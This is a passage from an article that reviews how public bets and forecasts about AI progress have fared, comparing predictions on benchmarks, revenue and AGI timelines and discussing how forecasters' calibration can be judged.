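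The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turning any published proof into a form a computer can check. The bet was still open in late 2026. Progress on games and formal proofs has been very fast, and a panel of judges might well accept several of the others. But three of the tasks are to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, all with little or no human help. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must manage at least one of these three. Recent results in mathematics give him some hope of the Nobel-calibre discovery.

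In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who thought talk of imminent AGI was overblown, publicly offered to bet people who expected AGI soon up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of seven things would happen before 2026. The seven included a score above 90% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, a billion-dollar training run, and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away about as fast as a person. Some people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, and Besiroglu that December. By the end of 2025 the robot condition had not been met, but AI had passed 90% on MATH and reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad, so they were right to concede unless the olympiad condition is read very strictly.

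Barnett did better when he bet on progress. In January 2023 ChatGPT got a D on an economics exam set by Bryan Caplan of George Mason University. Caplan then bet Barnett $500 that no AI would get A's on at least five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam about two months later, and Caplan said he expected to lose.

Even small bets can be hard to settle. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader $100 that within three years an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key. He declared victory after three months, but readers disagreed about whether the pictures were close enough, and he withdrew the claim. He won in 2025, almost three years after making the bet, with pictures from an OpenAI model.

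In every settled bet, the person who expected faster progress won. But there are too few of these bets to prove much, and most are about computer tasks that someone can grade. No public bet on AGI itself has paid out.

### Too slow on tests, too fast on the world

Sceptics have generally expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did. Superforecasters and most experts underestimated scores in mathematics and programming, often by years, though the enthusiasts in AI Digest's survey got them about right. The claim that enthusiasts expect everything else to happen too soon seems less well supported.

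The second half needs changing, because revenue is a broad effect and nearly everyone underestimated it, including the enthusiasts. The share of work tasks done with AI also grew faster than most forecasters expected. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 is an exception that may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Dwarkesh Patel remarked in 2025 that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expected, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines expected. The 2026 revenue figures make his claim about usefulness look doubtful.

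Enthusiasts have predicted progress too early mainly when they said that AI would take over a whole kind of work by a certain date. Amodei's forecast about code and the general pace of *AI 2027* are examples. Todd's rule of thumb is that things AI company leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to eighteen. Amodei's forecast fits this rule if AI's share of code passed 90% by September 2026, and was slightly worse if that happened later. Conjecture's estimate of six months for each obstacle looks similarly short, since the solved problems typically took about a year even when counted from the latest reasonable starting dates.

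Tripling the estimate may be a useful correction for forecasts about the next year or two, but that factor comes from tasks that AI did eventually manage. Applying it to every claim about AGI would be a mistake, because an obstacle that needs a new idea could take much longer than three times the estimate.

### What the record can show about AGI

A good forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Sarma and colleagues say AGI forecasting has too few, and AGI itself will provide only one. Calibration therefore has to be checked on forecasts about test scores and revenue instead.

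The missed forecasts also represent fewer independent outcomes than their number suggests. Most of the misses in Todd's collection happened because AI kept improving at its faster post-2024 rate. A forecaster who didn't expect that would have predicted slower progress than occurred on FrontierMath, programming, time horizons and perhaps revenue.

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive often agree about next year's test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people in AI Digest's survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the small advantage of those with longer timelines could easily have been chance. Epoch's explanation is that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that high scores are weak evidence that AGI is close. At the time, Eli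 Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median AGI date of about 2031, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. If both correctly predict a score of 90%, the result is no reason to prefer one timeline to the other.

The most informative forecasts are near-term ones to which such people assign very different probabilities. One example is the forecast by Lifland and colleagues that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. Somebody who thinks AGI is decades away should give this a very small chance, and the outcome will be known within about a year, as long as the companies let outsiders see enough to judge.
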